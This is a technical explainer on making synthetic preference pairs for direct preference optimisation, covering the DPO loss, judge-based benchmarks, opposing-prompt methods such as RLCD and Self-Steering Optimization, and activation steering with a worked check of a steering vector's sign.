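# Steering-based synthetic preference data for direct preference optimisation

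## Preference pairs, DPO and steering

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt and two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Training makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, and over thousands of pairs the model's writing shifts towards the kind of answer marked chosen. Developers use DPO after pretraining the model on a large body of text, and usually after fine-tuning it on example conversations, to make its answers more helpful, more honest or safer.

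People originally supplied the labels. With synthetic preference data, a model does some or all of that work by writing the answers, choosing the better one, or both. In the steering-based version, a developer changes a model's instructions, internal activations or weights to make it produce one answer that is meant to be better and one that is meant to be worse. Nobody has to compare the two, because the developer already knows which is which.

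### How people label a pair, and why developers look for a substitute

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, describes the usual way to collect preference pairs. A developer gives a fine-tuned model a prompt and samples two answers. A human labeller reads both and picks one, and the record contains only that choice, without a score or reason.

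Researchers commonly describe such choices with the Bradley–Terry model, in which every answer has a hidden reward and the chance of a labeller picking one answer over another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Because the choice is a matter of probability, the model allows for disagreement between labellers. If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being picked. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance.

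Human labelling is slow and expensive. *What is AlpacaEval?*, a glossary page by the software vendor Klu, reproduces figures from a benchmark's repository. It lists crowdworkers at $300 and about ten hours per thousand comparisons, and a GPT-4 judge at $13.60 and 24 minutes. At those rates, labelling 60,000 pairs would cost a little over $800 with GPT-4 and $18,000 with crowdworkers, who are among the cheapest human labellers.

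The labels this money buys are also noisy. In the same list, a single crowdworker matched the majority verdict 65.7% of the time, and the GPT-4 judge matched it 69.2% of the time. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) used different questions and counted agreement differently. It found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. In both cases, the model judge was roughly as reliable as one more human opinion, which doesn't establish that its verdicts were correct.

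Preference pairs also become outdated during training. Song (2026) stresses in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, a survey of how developers build this kind of data, that the data depend on the model being trained. Once training has changed the policy model (the model that DPO is updating), pairs from its earlier version may show answers it no longer gives, and a new round of human labelling costs as much as the last one. Xiang, Yu and colleagues (2024) add in *Self-Steering Optimization* that human annotators have limits, which will matter more as models take on work that annotators cannot easily check.

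### The DPO loss

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the older way to improve a model using preference pairs. It trains a separate reward model to predict which answer people would prefer, then uses reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers that score higher. A penalty, whose strength is set by β, keeps the language model close to a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the starting point.

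DPO drops the reward model and the reinforcement learning, and the derivation is short. The RLHF problem has a known exact solution: the best model's probability for an answer is the reference model's probability, multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the reward, and divided by a constant Z that makes all the probabilities add up to one. Computing Z would mean summing over every possible answer, which is impractical. Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation for the reward instead. With π for the policy model, π₀ for the reference model, x for the prompt and y for an answer:

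r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Z depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so Z cancels. What remains is the implicit reward:

r̂(x, y) = β [log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x)]

In words, an answer's implicit reward is β times the amount by which its log-probability has risen since training began. Write y⁺ for the chosen answer, y⁻ for the rejected one, and m for the margin between their implicit rewards. The loss for one pair is then

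L = −log σ(m), where m = r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻) and σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

and training minimises its average over all pairs. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out, the penalty for straying from the starting point has not disappeared. It enters through π₀.

The gradient shows what one training step does:

∇L = −β · σ(−m) · [∇ log π(y⁺|x) − ∇ log π(y⁻|x)]

A step against this gradient raises the chosen answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected answer's. The pair's weight, σ(−m), is large when the implicit reward ranks the two answers in the wrong order and small when it ranks them correctly by a wide margin. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight, the model could degenerate.

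Suppose that β = 0.1, a common setting, and that training has raised the chosen answer's log-probability by 2 relative to the reference model, making it about seven times as likely, and lowered the rejected answer's by 3, making it about a twentieth as likely. The implicit rewards are 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and 0.1 × (−3) = −0.3, so the margin is 0.5. The loss is −log σ(0.5), about 0.474, and the pair's weight in the gradient is σ(−0.5), about 0.378. Before training, the margin was zero, the loss 0.693 and the weight 0.5, so the pair still has about three quarters of its initial weight.

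| Margin m | Gap in log-probability change (β = 0.1) | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −5 | 0.974 | 0.622 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |

At a margin of 5, a pair's gradient weight is about one seventy-fifth of its starting value, and the pair could stay in the data for another thousand steps without changing the model much. This matters for synthetic data because a deliberately bad answer is often very easy to tell from a good one. The model can reach a wide margin early by using whichever feature most easily separates the two answers, and the subtler differences then get hardly any gradient.

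The loss also depends only on the difference between the two changes. If the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 1 and the rejected answer's falls by 6, the margin is again 0.5 and the loss again 0.474, even though the chosen answer has become less likely.

During training, developers usually watch reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the implicit reward favours the chosen answer. It measures how well the model fits the labels, not whether the labels are right, and a very high value can be a bad sign. In *ICON²*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared two sources of pairs for the same models. Reward accuracy climbed slowly to about 0.85 on pairs from activation steering, but rose quickly to 0.99 on pairs from two opposing instructions. They interpreted the rapid rise as a symptom of reward hacking, in which a model learns a surface cue such as tone or length instead of quality.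 Reward accuracy alone cannot prove this, because pairs that really do differ greatly in quality would also be easy to fit, but a rapid rise is a good reason for a developer to read the pairs.

### Writing the answers and labelling them

Making a preference pair means writing two answers and judging which is better. A person or a model can do either step. Song calls the steps response synthesis and preference evaluation, and treats them as separate design choices. In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, a model writes the answers and people only label them, so even human-labelled pairs can be partly synthetic.

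Preference labels can be assigned after the answers are written. A developer samples several ordinary answers to a prompt, has a judge compare or score them, and keeps a better and a worse one as the pair. The judge may be a reward model, a stronger language model, or the policy model itself, as in self-rewarding training. The quality of the labels depends on how well the judge can tell better answers from worse ones. This approach also requires extra samples, because two ordinary answers from one model are often about equally good. For one of their comparison methods, Chen and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt and used a reward model to pick the chosen and rejected ones.

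With steering, the developer decides the labels before the model generates either answer. They set up one condition that should produce good answers and another that should produce bad ones, run the model once under each to get a pair, and label each answer by the condition that produced it. If the model writes a good answer under the bad condition, the label is wrong, and the error goes unnoticed unless the developer adds a judge at the end to screen the pairs.

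Developers steer in several ways:

- With prompts. The model receives two opposing instructions, say one to answer accurately and fully and one to be vague and miss the point. This needs no access to the model's internals.
- Through activations. While a language model writes, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, the activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). A steering vector is a direction in that space, which a developer typically finds by comparing activations under a good instruction with those under a bad one. Adding the vector, multiplied by a number called the steering strength, tilts the writing towards the quality. Subtracting it tilts the writing away. ICON² makes its pairs like this.
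- With a trained data generator. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the policy model until its good and bad answers have the properties that the pairs need, uses the copy to write the data, and discards it. Self-Steering Optimization takes this route.

Researchers use steering vectors and special instructions both to control deployed models and to generate preference data. In a deployed model, the intervention has to run for every answer, and any damage to fluency or accuracy reaches the user directly. In a data pipeline, it runs only while the model is writing the pairs, and the developer can read, filter or discard them before training. DPO then uses the original prompt and the two answers, without the instruction or vector that produced them. Any lasting change is in the finished model's weights, and the model runs without steering. A clumsy intervention can still do harm, since the policy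 model may learn the traces that steering left in the text along with the intended quality.

### What a good pair needs

Xiang and colleagues name two properties that preference data should have. The first is label accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen answer really is better than the rejected one. The second is that the answers are on-policy, meaning that the unsteered policy model would be fairly likely to write them.

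Whether an answer is "fairly likely" is hard to judge from its total probability, because every long answer is improbable. Even if a model gives each of 200 tokens a high probability of 0.7, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻³¹. A sensible check is to compare the answer's average log-probability per token with that of the model's ordinary answers to the same prompt. The developer must compute both averages with the plain prompt, because an instruction to be unhelpful can make an otherwise very unlikely answer look natural.

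A method can easily gain one property and lose the other. Suppose a developer has a hundred prompts like "How long should I boil an egg?" and samples two ordinary answers to each. For the egg, the model writes "Seven minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a hard one" and "About eight minutes, then cool it under the tap". Both answers are on-policy because the model wrote them, but they are so similar that a judge has little basis for preferring one. Suppose the judge labels only 65 of the hundred pairs correctly. Every pair has the same weight at the start of training, so the 35 mislabelled pairs work against the 65 correct ones. If all the pairs pushed equally hard along the same line, the net push would equal that of 30 correct pairs.

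Suppose the developer tells the model to be useless and uses its reply, "Eggs are oval," as the rejected answer. Perhaps 98 of a hundred labels are now right. But the unsteered model would almost never answer a cooking question with the shape of an egg, and DPO can widen the margin just by making that answer rarer still. At β = 0.1, a further fall of 50 in its log-probability yields a margin of 5 even if the chosen answer's probability stays the same. The pair then contributes almost no gradient, though the answers people receive may hardly have changed.

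Xiang and colleagues argue that being on-policy matters mainly for the rejected answer, and mainly in models that already behave well. A raw model gives many bad answers and few good ones, so most of its improvement comes from making good answers more likely. A well-behaved model already gives good answers often, so the remaining task is to suppress the faults it actually has, and an absurdly bad rejected answer does not help with those. The argument is plausible, but it leaves open how far off-policy a rejected answer can be before it stops helping.

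Developers can measure both properties before training. For label accuracy, Xiang and colleagues asked a GPT-4 model whether the chosen answer was better in each of 200 sampled pairs, showing it each pair in both orders. For the other property, they computed the probability of the answers under the policy model. An accuracy figure from this kind of check measures agreement with one judge, so a developer who has people available should have them label a sample too.

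When a developer uses pairs written by another model, the mismatch exists from the start. To reduce it, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning the starting model on the chosen answers, then using the result as the reference model.

### How the benchmarks score a model

Most research on synthetic pairs reports results on AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. All three have a language model as judge.

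AlpacaEval 2.0 consists of 805 single-turn instructions, which both the tested model and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, answer. GPT-4 Turbo also acts as the judge, giving the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. Longer answers can easily inflate the raw score. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) tested this by changing the baseline model's prompt and comparing the new answers with its standard ones. Asking for as much detail as possible raised its win rate from 50% to 64.3%, and asking it to be concise lowered it to 22.9%.

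Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. It then sets the length term to zero to estimate the win rate if both answers were equally long. After the correction, the verbose and concise versions scored 51.6% and 41.9%. The win rate's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This length-controlled win rate is the number to look for in a paper. However, the correlation comes from 38 models that differ widely in ability, so it is weaker evidence about two versions of one small model trained on slightly different pairs.

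*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes Arena-Hard, a set of 500 demanding, mostly technical prompts filtered from 200,000 that users had typed into Chatbot Arena. A judge model, typically GPT-4 Turbo, compares each model's answers with those of an older GPT-4, version 0314. For each prompt, the judge first works out its own solution, then rates the two answers against each other on a five-point scale. It does this with the answers in both orders, giving 1,000 judgements per model, and a Bradley–Terry fit converts these into a win rate.

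MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from roleplay to mathematics. The judge scores each answer out of 10 without comparing it to another model's answer. With so few questions, the benchmark distinguishes models poorly. Li and colleagues measured how often each benchmark gave two leading models non-overlapping confidence intervals. This happened for 87.4% of model pairs on Arena-Hard, 83.2% on length-controlled AlpacaEval and 22.6% on MT-Bench. A difference of a few hundredths of a point on MT-Bench is therefore weak evidence that one way of making preference pairs is better than another.

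Model judges also have biases. Zheng and colleagues showed judges two similar answers and then swapped their order, and even GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. When they padded numbered lists with rephrased copies of the items, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the padded version better in 91% of cases, against 9% for GPT-4. Some judges seemed to favour their own writing, though the data were too limited to confirm this. If the judge that labels synthetic preference pairs shares a bias with the judge that scores the finished model, training on that bias raises the score whether or not people would like the answers better.

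Scores are comparable only when the opponent, the judge and the prompts are the same. PyPI's *alpaca eval*, the package page for the AlpacaEval tool, lists a default judge configuration for version 2.0, and results from any other judge are not comparable with results from that one. Klu notes that the official leaderboard has not changed since December 2024, and that its highest length-controlled win rate, 86.46%, belongs to a "null model" submitted to show how easily the test can be gamed. According to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, version 2.0 of Arena-Hard has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges, so its scores cannot be compared with those from the original 500 prompts.

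## Making pairs with opposing prompts

The most direct way to steer a model is to give it instructions. A developer takes a user's query and two principles, which are short guidelines describing a good answer and a bad one, and makes a pair in three steps:

1. Put the good principle in the system message (the instructions a model receives before the user's words) and have the model answer the query.
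2. Swap in the bad principle and have the model answer again.
3. Delete both principles and store the bare query with the two answers, the one from step 1 as chosen and the one from step 2 as rejected.

Step 3 matters because users won't supply the principle. If the stored prompts still contained it, DPO would mostly teach the model to follow a principle when the prompt includes one. Training on prompts without the principles pushes the model towards the good behaviour by default.

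Xiang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write a new pair of principles for every query. One query asked for three similes in order of some shared characteristic. The good principle was to name the characteristic, explain the reasoning and give the ordered list, and the bad one was to ignore the task and offer unrelated information. In one worked example they gave the model, a user wants a list of English swear words, and the good principle is to decline politely while the bad one is to list them. A developer building a dictionary would want those labels reversed, so it helps to read a sample of the principles before generating 60,000 pairs from them.

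Principles like these also affect length. The good ones tend to call for detail, steps and extra context, and the bad ones for minimal, vague answers, so the chosen answer will often be longer. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) built its pairs by sampling several answers and scoring them with a judge model, then discarded any pair in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. The same filter works on pairs from opposing prompts.

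### From Constitutional AI to RLCD

The idea grew out of Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. In that method, a model answers the same prompt twice, and a scoring model picks the answer that better fits a written principle. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) pointed out that two answers to one prompt are often equally good or equally bad. In their example, both answers helped a user spread a damaging claim about someone, yet the scoring model rated one clearly above the other. They instead used a different prompt for each answer and labelled the answers according to their prompts.

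Yang and colleagues gave two rules for writing the prompts. The good prompt should be more likely than the bad one to bring out the desired quality, and the two should otherwise be worded as similarly as possible, since any other difference between them can also end up in the pairs. They thought the second rule was often more important. Their own prompts differed only in a short description in parentheses, such as "harmless" versus "harmful". The paragraph-long principles that a 72B model writes can differ in many more ways.

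RLCD trained a reward model on its pairs and then used reinforcement learning, so it did not test DPO. When Llama 7B wrote the pairs, GPT-4 preferred the resulting model to one trained in the Constitutional AI style in 85% of comparisons for both harmlessness and helpfulness. When Llama 30B wrote them, the figures were 60% for harmlessness, 48% for helpfulness and 36% for story outlines. Human raters compared 200 answers per task and also saw almost no difference in helpfulness at 30B.

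In another experiment that helps explain the change, Yang and colleagues kept RLCD's answers but had the model that wrote them relabel the pairs. At 7B, the original prompt-based labels produced the better model in 86% of harmlessness comparisons. At 30B, the two sets of labels performed similarly on harmlessness and helpfulness, and relabelling did better on story outlines. Prompt-based labels are therefore most useful when the model writes better than it judges. These were base models from 2023, and a small current model may judge well enough to reduce the advantage of prompt-based labels.

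Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) combined opposing prompts with DPO in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*. They trained Llama 2 7B on safety prompts and had GPT-4 compare the results. Their model won 53% of comparisons and lost 24% against a version trained on pairs from a single prompt. It won 45% and lost 34% against a version trained with DPO on the dataset's human-labelled pairs. Some of that second lead may come from the answers rather than the labels, because the model being trained had not written the answers in the human-labelled pairs.

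They also found that many of the prompt-based labels were doubtful. Write x⁺ for the query with the good prompt, x⁻ for the query with the bad one, and y⁺ and y⁻ for the answers they produced. For every pair, Liu and colleagues computed

R = log [π(y⁺|x⁺) / π(y⁺|x⁻)] − log [π(y⁻|x⁺) / π(y⁻|x⁻)]

R is high when the good prompt makes the chosen answer much more likely and does little for the rejected one. GPT-4 judged the chosen answer better in only 35% of pairs with R between 0 and 10, though some of the others may have been ties. It did so in 80% of pairs with R above 30. On 1,000 pairs that people had labelled, the sign of R matched the human label 79.4% of the time, compared with 56.8% when the same 7B model was asked directly which answer was better. On answers the model had not written itself, R agreed with people only 51% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Liu and colleagues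 used R to set how far apart DPO should push each pair. A developer could also drop low-scoring pairs, which takes four probability calculations per pair and no judge.

### How Self-Steering Optimization works

R helps with label accuracy but does nothing to keep the rejected answers on-policy. Self-Steering Optimization (SSO), the method of Xiang and colleagues, tries to fix both problems by training a separate model to write the pairs:

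1. A principle generator writes a good and a bad principle for each query.
2. The policy model answers 8,000 of the queries three times: with the good principle (y⁺), with the bad principle (y⁻) and with no principle (y°).
3. A copy of the policy model trains on these answers and becomes the data generator.
4. The data generator answers all of the roughly 60,000 queries under both principles. The policy model trains on those pairs with ordinary DPO, and the developer discards the generator.

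The generator's loss has a part for each principle. Write L_DPO(x; a, b) for the DPO loss on prompt x with a as the chosen answer and b as the rejected one, and L_SFT(x; a) = −log π(a|x) for the usual fine-tuning loss, which simply makes answer a more likely. Then

L_SSO = L⁺ + L⁻

L⁺ = L_DPO(x⁺; y⁺, y⁻) + γ L_SFT(x⁺; y⁺)

L⁻ = L_DPO(x⁻; y°, y⁺) + γ L_SFT(x⁻; y°)

with γ set to 0.1 to keep training stable. L⁺ teaches the generator to write the good answer and avoid the bad one when it sees the good principle, which keeps the two kinds of answer apart.

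For L⁻, SSO rewards the unprompted answer y° under the bad principle, instead of y⁻. Mirroring L⁺ would mean rewarding y⁻ over y⁺, but a model told to be bad can produce almost anything, and rewarding its answer could move the rejected answers even further from the policy model's normal behaviour.

For the earlier query about boiling an egg, y⁺ might give times for soft and hard yolks and explain how to stop the cooking, y⁻ might be "Eggs are oval", and y° might be "About eight minutes, then cool it under the tap". The mirrored loss would train the generator to respond to a bad principle with irrelevant answers like y⁻. SSO's loss instead trains it to respond with answers like y° and steers it away from answers like y⁺. The resulting pair contrasts an unusually good answer with an ordinary one, so DPO lowers the probability of an answer the model would actually write.

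The drawback is a smaller gap in quality. "Eggs are oval" is certainly worse than y⁺, but the eight-minute answer is worse only if the good principle improved on the model's default, which it may not have done for a simple factual question.

### The results on Llama 3 and Qwen2

Xiang and colleagues tested SSO on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. For each model, they used the official release, which its developer had already aligned, and a version that had only been fine-tuned on example conversations. They compared SSO with training on the original pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that GPT-4 labelled. All the methods used UltraFeedback's queries. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, first with DPO as the training loss and then with IPO, an alternative loss.

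| Model | Loss | Start | UltraFeedback | Plain opposing prompts | SSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, fine-tuned | DPO | 20.6 | 22.0 | 29.5 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2, fine-tuned | DPO | 20.1 | 20.2 | 37.7 | 43.0 |
| Llama 3, aligned | DPO | 20.1 | 23.8 | 23.8 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2, aligned | DPO | 19.5 | 20.4 | 34.7 | 36.5 |
| Llama 3, fine-tuned | IPO | 20.6 | 48.1 | 47.9 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2, fine-tuned | IPO | 20.1 | 43.9 | 44.8 | 46.2 |
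| Llama 3, aligned | IPO | 20.1 | 32.1 | 30.1 | 32.4 |
| Qwen2, aligned | IPO | 19.5 | 30.9 | 27.8 | 28.4 |

With DPO, SSO came first on all four models. It also raised the fine-tuned Llama model's scores on tests with checkable answers. On IFEval, which measures whether a model follows explicit instructions such as word limits, the score rose from 24.9 to 50.3, compared with 43.6 with UltraFeedback. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it rose from 75.6 to 80.5.

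Gains were smaller on the aligned models, and some scores fell. The aligned Qwen2 model's GSM8K score dropped from 81.0 to 78.5 after SSO, while UltraFeedback raised it to 82.3. Its raw AlpacaEval win rate rose from 17.2 to 49.4, far above its length-controlled rate of 36.5, which suggests its answers became much longer.

The starting scores listed for the aligned Llama model, 20.1 length-controlled and 13.2 raw, are the same as those for the fine-tuned Qwen2 model, which may be a copying error. *SimPO* (2024), which introduced a competitor to DPO, reports 26.0 for the same Llama model before any further training. If that is closer to the truth, SSO's 25.6 is no improvement on this benchmark. The model's Arena-Hard score does rise, from 20.7 to 25.2.

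Xiang and colleagues tested the design by removing parts of the method, and the AlpacaEval results support it. For the fine-tuned Llama model, plain opposing prompts gave a win rate of 29.5. Adding only L⁺ raised it to 33.6, adding only L⁻ to 32.0, and adding both to 35.0. Replacing L⁻ with its mirrored version lowered the win rate from 35.0 to 31.8 on Llama and from 43.0 to 38.6 on Qwen2. The Arena-Hard results give weaker support. Full SSO scored 29.6 and plain opposing prompts 27.9, with confidence intervals of about two points either way, and adding only L⁺ scored slightly below plain opposing prompts.

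In the GPT-4 check of 200 queries, SSO's labels were at least as accurate as those from plain opposing prompts. Xiang and colleagues plotted this result without giving the percentages, and with a sample of 200, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of more than five points. They also found that SSO's answers were, on average, more probable under the policy model. That average includes both chosen and rejected answers, so it does not directly show that the rejected ones became more on-policy, which was the purpose of L⁻.

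A reward model trained on SSO's pairs scored 80.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers. Models trained on UltraFeedback and on pairs from plain opposing prompts scored 79.5 and 78.9. SSO's small lead over UltraFeedback came from reasoning questions, where it scored 88.3 against 80.2. SSO scored lowest of the three on the hard chat questions.

Xiang and colleagues describe SSO as working without external models, but they used a 72B model to write the principles, about ten times the size of the models being trained. They repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct writing the principles. The fine-tuned Llama model still reached 34.0, but Qwen2 dropped from 43.0 to 38.6. With these weaker principles, SSO led plain opposing prompts by a little over two points on both models, compared with more than five when the 72B model wrote them. A small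 principle generator can work, but much of SSO's extra benefit seems to depend on good principles.

### How much depends on the loss

The lower half of the table changes the picture. IPO, short for identity preference optimisation, uses the same pairs as DPO but a different loss. With h for the chosen answer's change in log-probability minus the rejected answer's,

L_IPO = (h − 1/(2τ))²

DPO's loss keeps falling as h grows, whereas IPO's loss is lowest at a target h set by τ and rises on either side of it. At τ = 0.1 the target is h = 5, which would give a DPO margin of 0.5 at β = 0.1.

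For the fine-tuned Llama model, switching from DPO to IPO on the same UltraFeedback pairs added 26 points, while keeping DPO and switching from UltraFeedback to SSO added 13. Averaged over the four models, SSO's lead over UltraFeedback was 13.4 points with DPO and 0.9 with IPO, and UltraFeedback scored higher on the aligned Qwen2 model. SSO's lead over plain opposing prompts shrank less, from 3.6 points with DPO to 2.0 with IPO.

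*SimPO* reports a comparison in which each loss was carefully tuned separately, and DPO beat IPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval in all four set-ups, so IPO is not simply the better loss. For a Llama 3 8B fine-tuned model trained on UltraFeedback, DPO raised the score from 6.2 to 18.2 and IPO raised it to 14.4. Xiang and colleagues gained only 1.4 points from the same data. A plausible explanation is that the learning rate and β they chose with a simple search suited the synthetic pairs but not UltraFeedback. If so, the DPO rows of the table overstate how much better the synthetic data are.

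Even a well-tuned comparison may depend on the benchmark. *LSC-DPO* (2026) reran Arena-Hard, with newer judging set-ups, on the Llama 3 models that SimPO's developers had released. Each now scored below the fine-tuned model it started from, and the IPO model's score fell from 17.8 to 1.4. Nobody has published a similar rerun for SSO, so its AlpacaEval scores are best read as results for one judge.

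### How much the rejected answer matters

SSO goes to some trouble to produce better rejected answers. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, looked at whether that is where the benefit lies. They worked out which model DPO would arrive at if it could minimise its loss perfectly. With π_w for the distribution of chosen answers and π_l for the distribution of rejected ones, and assuming the two are drawn independently,

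π_DPO(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · [π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x)]^(1/β)

An answer gains probability if it is more common among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones. If the rejected answers are what the reference model would normally write, then π_l = π₀, and at β = 1 the formula reduces to π_w, so the trained model writes like the chosen answers. SSO's L⁻ is designed to produce a similar situation. DPO then teaches the model to answer as if the good principle were always in the prompt, and a smaller β exaggerates the difference.

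Making a rejected answer even worse has little effect in this formula, because it mostly changes π_l for answers that were already rare among the chosen ones. Experiments support this. Pan and colleagues ranked five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt with a reward model, then trained a Llama 3.1 8B model with a starting win rate of 12.7 on different combinations of those answers.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Length-controlled win rate |
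|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Second best | 33.6 |
| Second best | Worst | 30.9 |
| Second worst | Worst | 25.8 |

Keeping the best answer as chosen but using the second best instead of the worst as rejected reduced performance by 3 points. Lowering the quality of the chosen answer while keeping the worst as rejected reduced it by up to 11 points.

Xiang and colleagues' concern was whether the rejected answers are on-policy, rather than how bad they are, and Pan and colleagues' results partly support them. Mixing in 10% of pairs with on-policy rejected answers raised the win rate from 34.5 to 39.4 when the chosen answers were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when the chosen answers were poor. So on-policy rejected answers are useful, but a developer should first make sure that the good principle produces answers that are actually good.

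### Choosing between these methods

Plain opposing prompts are the sensible place to start. For 60,000 queries, they need 120,000 generated answers and no judge. SSO adds another 24,000 answers and a training run for the generator, and Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that its overhead is relatively high. In their experiments, SSO scored between half a point and five and a half points higher than plain opposing prompts. A developer who has not yet tried several learning rates, values of β and perhaps a second loss will probably gain more from doing so than from adding SSO. Every dataset in a comparison needs its own tuning.

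Some of SSO's benefit may be available without the generator. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model to refuse unsafe requests. The chosen answers were refusals the model wrote under a system prompt, and the rejected answers were its ordinary replies. This gives the same contrast as SSO, a well-prompted answer against an unprompted one, but steers only one answer per pair. The report also describes using human-written refusals as the chosen answers. The model assigned these low probability, and training on them made it refuse too often and forget other abilities. Training on its own refusals had neither effect. This method works best where the ordinary answer is reliably worse, as when a model complies with dangerous requests. In other cases, the pairs' labels need to be checked.

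Fine-tuning a copy of the model on the chosen answers alone is also worthwhile, because it shows whether the rejected ones add anything. When Pan and colleagues drew the rejected answers from the model as it trained, DPO reached 37.6, and fine-tuning on the same chosen answers reached 35.8. *Value Alignment from Unstructured Text* (Padhi, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2024) used a larger model to answer many questions twice, once following IBM's business conduct guidelines and once contradicting them. A 7B model fine-tuned on separate questions and answers about the guidelines won 60.3% of comparisons with the other methods. Further training with DPO on the opposing pairs raised this to 61.5%, a difference well within the margin of error. In the same experiment with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, DPO made the result slightly worse.

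Bad principles should also vary. If a developer uses the same one everywhere, the rejected answers all fail in the same way, and DPO can widen the margin by suppressing that one fault. *RLCSD* (2026) found a related problem in reinforcement learning when comparing a model's token probabilities under a correct hint and a wrong one. With a single wrong hint, the signal could point in the wrong direction about half the time, and averaging over several wrong hints cut this to under 8%. The equivalent in a DPO pipeline is to spread different bad principles across the queries, each describing a fault users actually meet, such as a missed condition or a confident error.

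## Making pairs by steering activations

Activation steering also starts from opposing prompts, but uses them only to find a steering vector. The model then answers the query without either prompt, once with the vector added to its activations and once with it subtracted. The developer can adjust the strength of the steering, which is difficult with a written instruction.

Steering requires access to the model's activations as it generates text, so the developer needs the model's weights. For this reason, the experiments in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) used smaller open models.

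The main example for DPO is ICON², which Chen and colleagues presented at EMNLP 2025. It extracts steering vectors, has the model generate instructions, filters them, and then generates two steered answers to each remaining instruction.

### Extracting the vectors

ICON² has four criteria: honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and a general standard. Each has two opposing system prompts. The helpfulness prompts are "You are a helpful assistant" and "You are a helpless assistant". The prompts for the general standard are much longer. The good one lists more than a dozen qualities, and the bad one lists their opposites and tells the model to share false information when necessary.

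For each criterion, Chen and colleagues did the following:

1. They took 1,024 instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset, and ran each through the model under both system prompts.
2. At every layer, they recorded the activations of the last token. Each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so only the last one can reflect the whole input.
3. They subtracted the activations under the bad prompt from those under the good one.
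4. At every layer, they reduced the 1,024 differences to a single direction.

With p⁺ and p⁻ for the system prompts, xᵢ for an instruction and h for the last token's activations at one layer, the difference is

vᵢ = h(p⁺, xᵢ) − h(p⁻, xᵢ)

The subtraction removes much of what the activations encode about the instruction itself and leaves the effect of the prompts. The last step uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. With Σ for the covariance matrix of the differences, the first principal component u is the vector w of length 1 that maximises

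wᵀ Σ w

### Why the sign needs checking

Suppose that a layer has only two activations and that three instructions give these values:

| Instruction | Good prompt | Bad prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 5) | (2, 3) | (−1, 2) |
| B | (0, 7) | (2, 3) | (−2, 4) |
| C | (2, 9) | (5, 3) | (−3, 6) |

The differences all lie on one line, so the first component is that line's direction, u = (−0.447, 0.894). If the activations are (3, 4) while the model is writing an answer, adding u moves them to (2.55, 4.89), towards the good prompt, and subtracting half of u moves them to (3.22, 3.55), towards the bad one.

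However, −u = (0.447, −0.894) is an equally valid first component, because w appears twice in wᵀΣw and reversing its sign leaves the value unchanged. If the software returned −u, the model would write the "chosen" answer with its activation pushed towards the bad prompt, to (3.45, 3.11), and every pair in the dataset would be labelled backwards. DPO would still run normally, and reward accuracy could look excellent despite the reversed labels.

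Software sets the sign by arbitrary rules, which *Aggregating treatment effects across multiple outcomes* (2026) compares. R's princomp function makes the first entry nonnegative by default, so here it would return −u. Matlab makes the largest entry positive and Stata makes the sum of the entries positive, so both would return u. None of these rules depends on which prompt was the good one.

The developer can check the sign in one line of code by averaging the differences, which gives (−2, 4) here, and taking the dot product with u. The result is 4.47, so the sign is right. If it were negative, the developer would multiply u by −1. Each combination of layer and criterion needs its own check, because PCA runs separately for each. ICON² steers 11 layers with four criteria, so there are 44 signs to check. If only some are wrong, the pushes partly cancel, and the contrast within each pair looks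 weak rather than reversed.

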